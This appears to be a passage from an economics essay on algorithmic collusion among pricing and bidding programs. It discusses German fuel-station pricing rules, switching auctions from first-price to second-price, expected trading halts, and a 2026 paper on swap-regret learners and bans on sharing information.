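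Prices changed far less often, according to a July statement from Germany's competition authority, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026). This is compatible with a larger gap between the day's high and low. Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* reports that 2,995 of 15,240 stations raised prices outside the permitted time in the first six weeks. By September, the upper house of parliament was considering the rule's future, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted that prices had not fallen as hoped.

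Limiting price cuts as well would slow retaliation, but it would also slow competition. It would probably not make collusion unprofitable, because sellers that reprice once a day still value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's.

### Changing the auction format

Bidders can also collude by keeping their bids low. Sivachandran and Paleja report that Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) disrupted this kind of collusion in advertising auctions by switching from a first-price format, in which the winner pays its own bid, to a second-price format, in which it pays the next-highest bid.

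Suppose two bidders each value an advertising slot at 1.00. If both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. Either could earn 0.79 by bidding 0.21, until the other responded. In a second-price auction, a bidder can bid its full value of 1.00. Against a bid of 0.20, it wins every time and pays only 0.20. No other bid would earn it more, whatever its rival does, so a learner doesn't have to work out how little it can bid and still win.

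Bidders could still collude in other ways. If one bids 1.00 and the other bids zero, the winner pays nothing and the loser cannot profit by bidding more. The two could take turns winning, and the auctioneer would earn nothing.

### Trading halts that traders see coming

Regulators try to stop destructive feedback in financial markets by pausing trading. When traders expect a halt, whether it works depends on what they would lose by waiting.

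An expected halt can help the fund described earlier. Without one, there are two equilibria when the quality of the fund's investments is between 0.50 and 0.76, and fear alone could cause a run. If everyone knows that the fund will suspend payments once 10 of the 30 active investors have redeemed, those who leave can do only limited damage. Staying is then the better choice whenever quality is above 0.53, even if everyone else tries to leave, so the suspension removes most of that range.

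In a falling market, an expected halt can have the opposite effect. Suppose a share trades at 94, its price will next move to 96 or 93, and trading stops at 93. A trader that could always sell at 93 would sell now only if it put the chance of a fall above two-thirds. If the halt prevents that sale and the trader expects the market to reopen at 91, it sells now when it puts the chance above 40 per cent. Early sales push the price towards 93, which gives others more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It disappears if traders expect the market to reopen at 94 or higher.

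A trader that predicts others well might exploit a known halt threshold by selling early, pushing the price down to the threshold and buying back after the halt. Keeping the threshold secret or setting it at random would make this harder to time, although traders would still know that a halt becomes more likely as the price falls. The simulations described earlier do not show whether learning traders would discover this strategy. Researchers could test this by adding a halt to the same simulated markets and comparing a known threshold with a random one.

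### Whether learning can avoid exchanging information

Some remedies try to stop programs from sharing information, even indirectly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a complete ban on such sharing would also rule out good competitive learning. Their example is a learner with three actions that faces one change in conditions.

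| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in rounds 1–500 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff in rounds 501–1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 in total, but a learner without swap regret earns at least 250 because its choices follow the change in conditions. It has to choose action 1 in the first half, which earns it 250. It can keep choosing action 1 for at most 250 rounds after the change, because beyond that it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It must then choose action 2 for at least 250 rounds, which leaves its total at 250 or more.

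When the opponent is also a learner, its gradually changing behaviour can serve as the changing conditions. The two learners' actions then become correlated, and a learner without swap regret can profit from information in the history of play, even though neither has sent a message. Hartline and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in some games if the opponent uses any of a broad class of algorithms that adjust gradually.

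The proof does not show that such exchange is unavoidable in every market. In the standard logit market, learners without swap regret settle close to the competitive price, where their prices reveal little more information. Hartline and colleagues accept that their worst-case games may not be typical, but argue that a blanket ban would still harm the markets where programs need this information to find competitive prices.

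Their argument is strongest against laws that restrict learning from public prices, such as New York's rule on rents. It also shows a weakness of CURB, which discourages sellers from responding to a rival's price cuts for any reason. The regret audit avoids this problem. If two hotels both charged more on weekdays because business travellers arrive then, they would pass the audit as long as each price was close to the best reply.

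The argument is a much weaker defence for firms that pool confidential data through a common supplier, because a program can learn from market outcomes without seeing a rival's private records. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They favour judging separate learners by their outcomes and giving legal protection to programs that pass a statistical test such as the audit.
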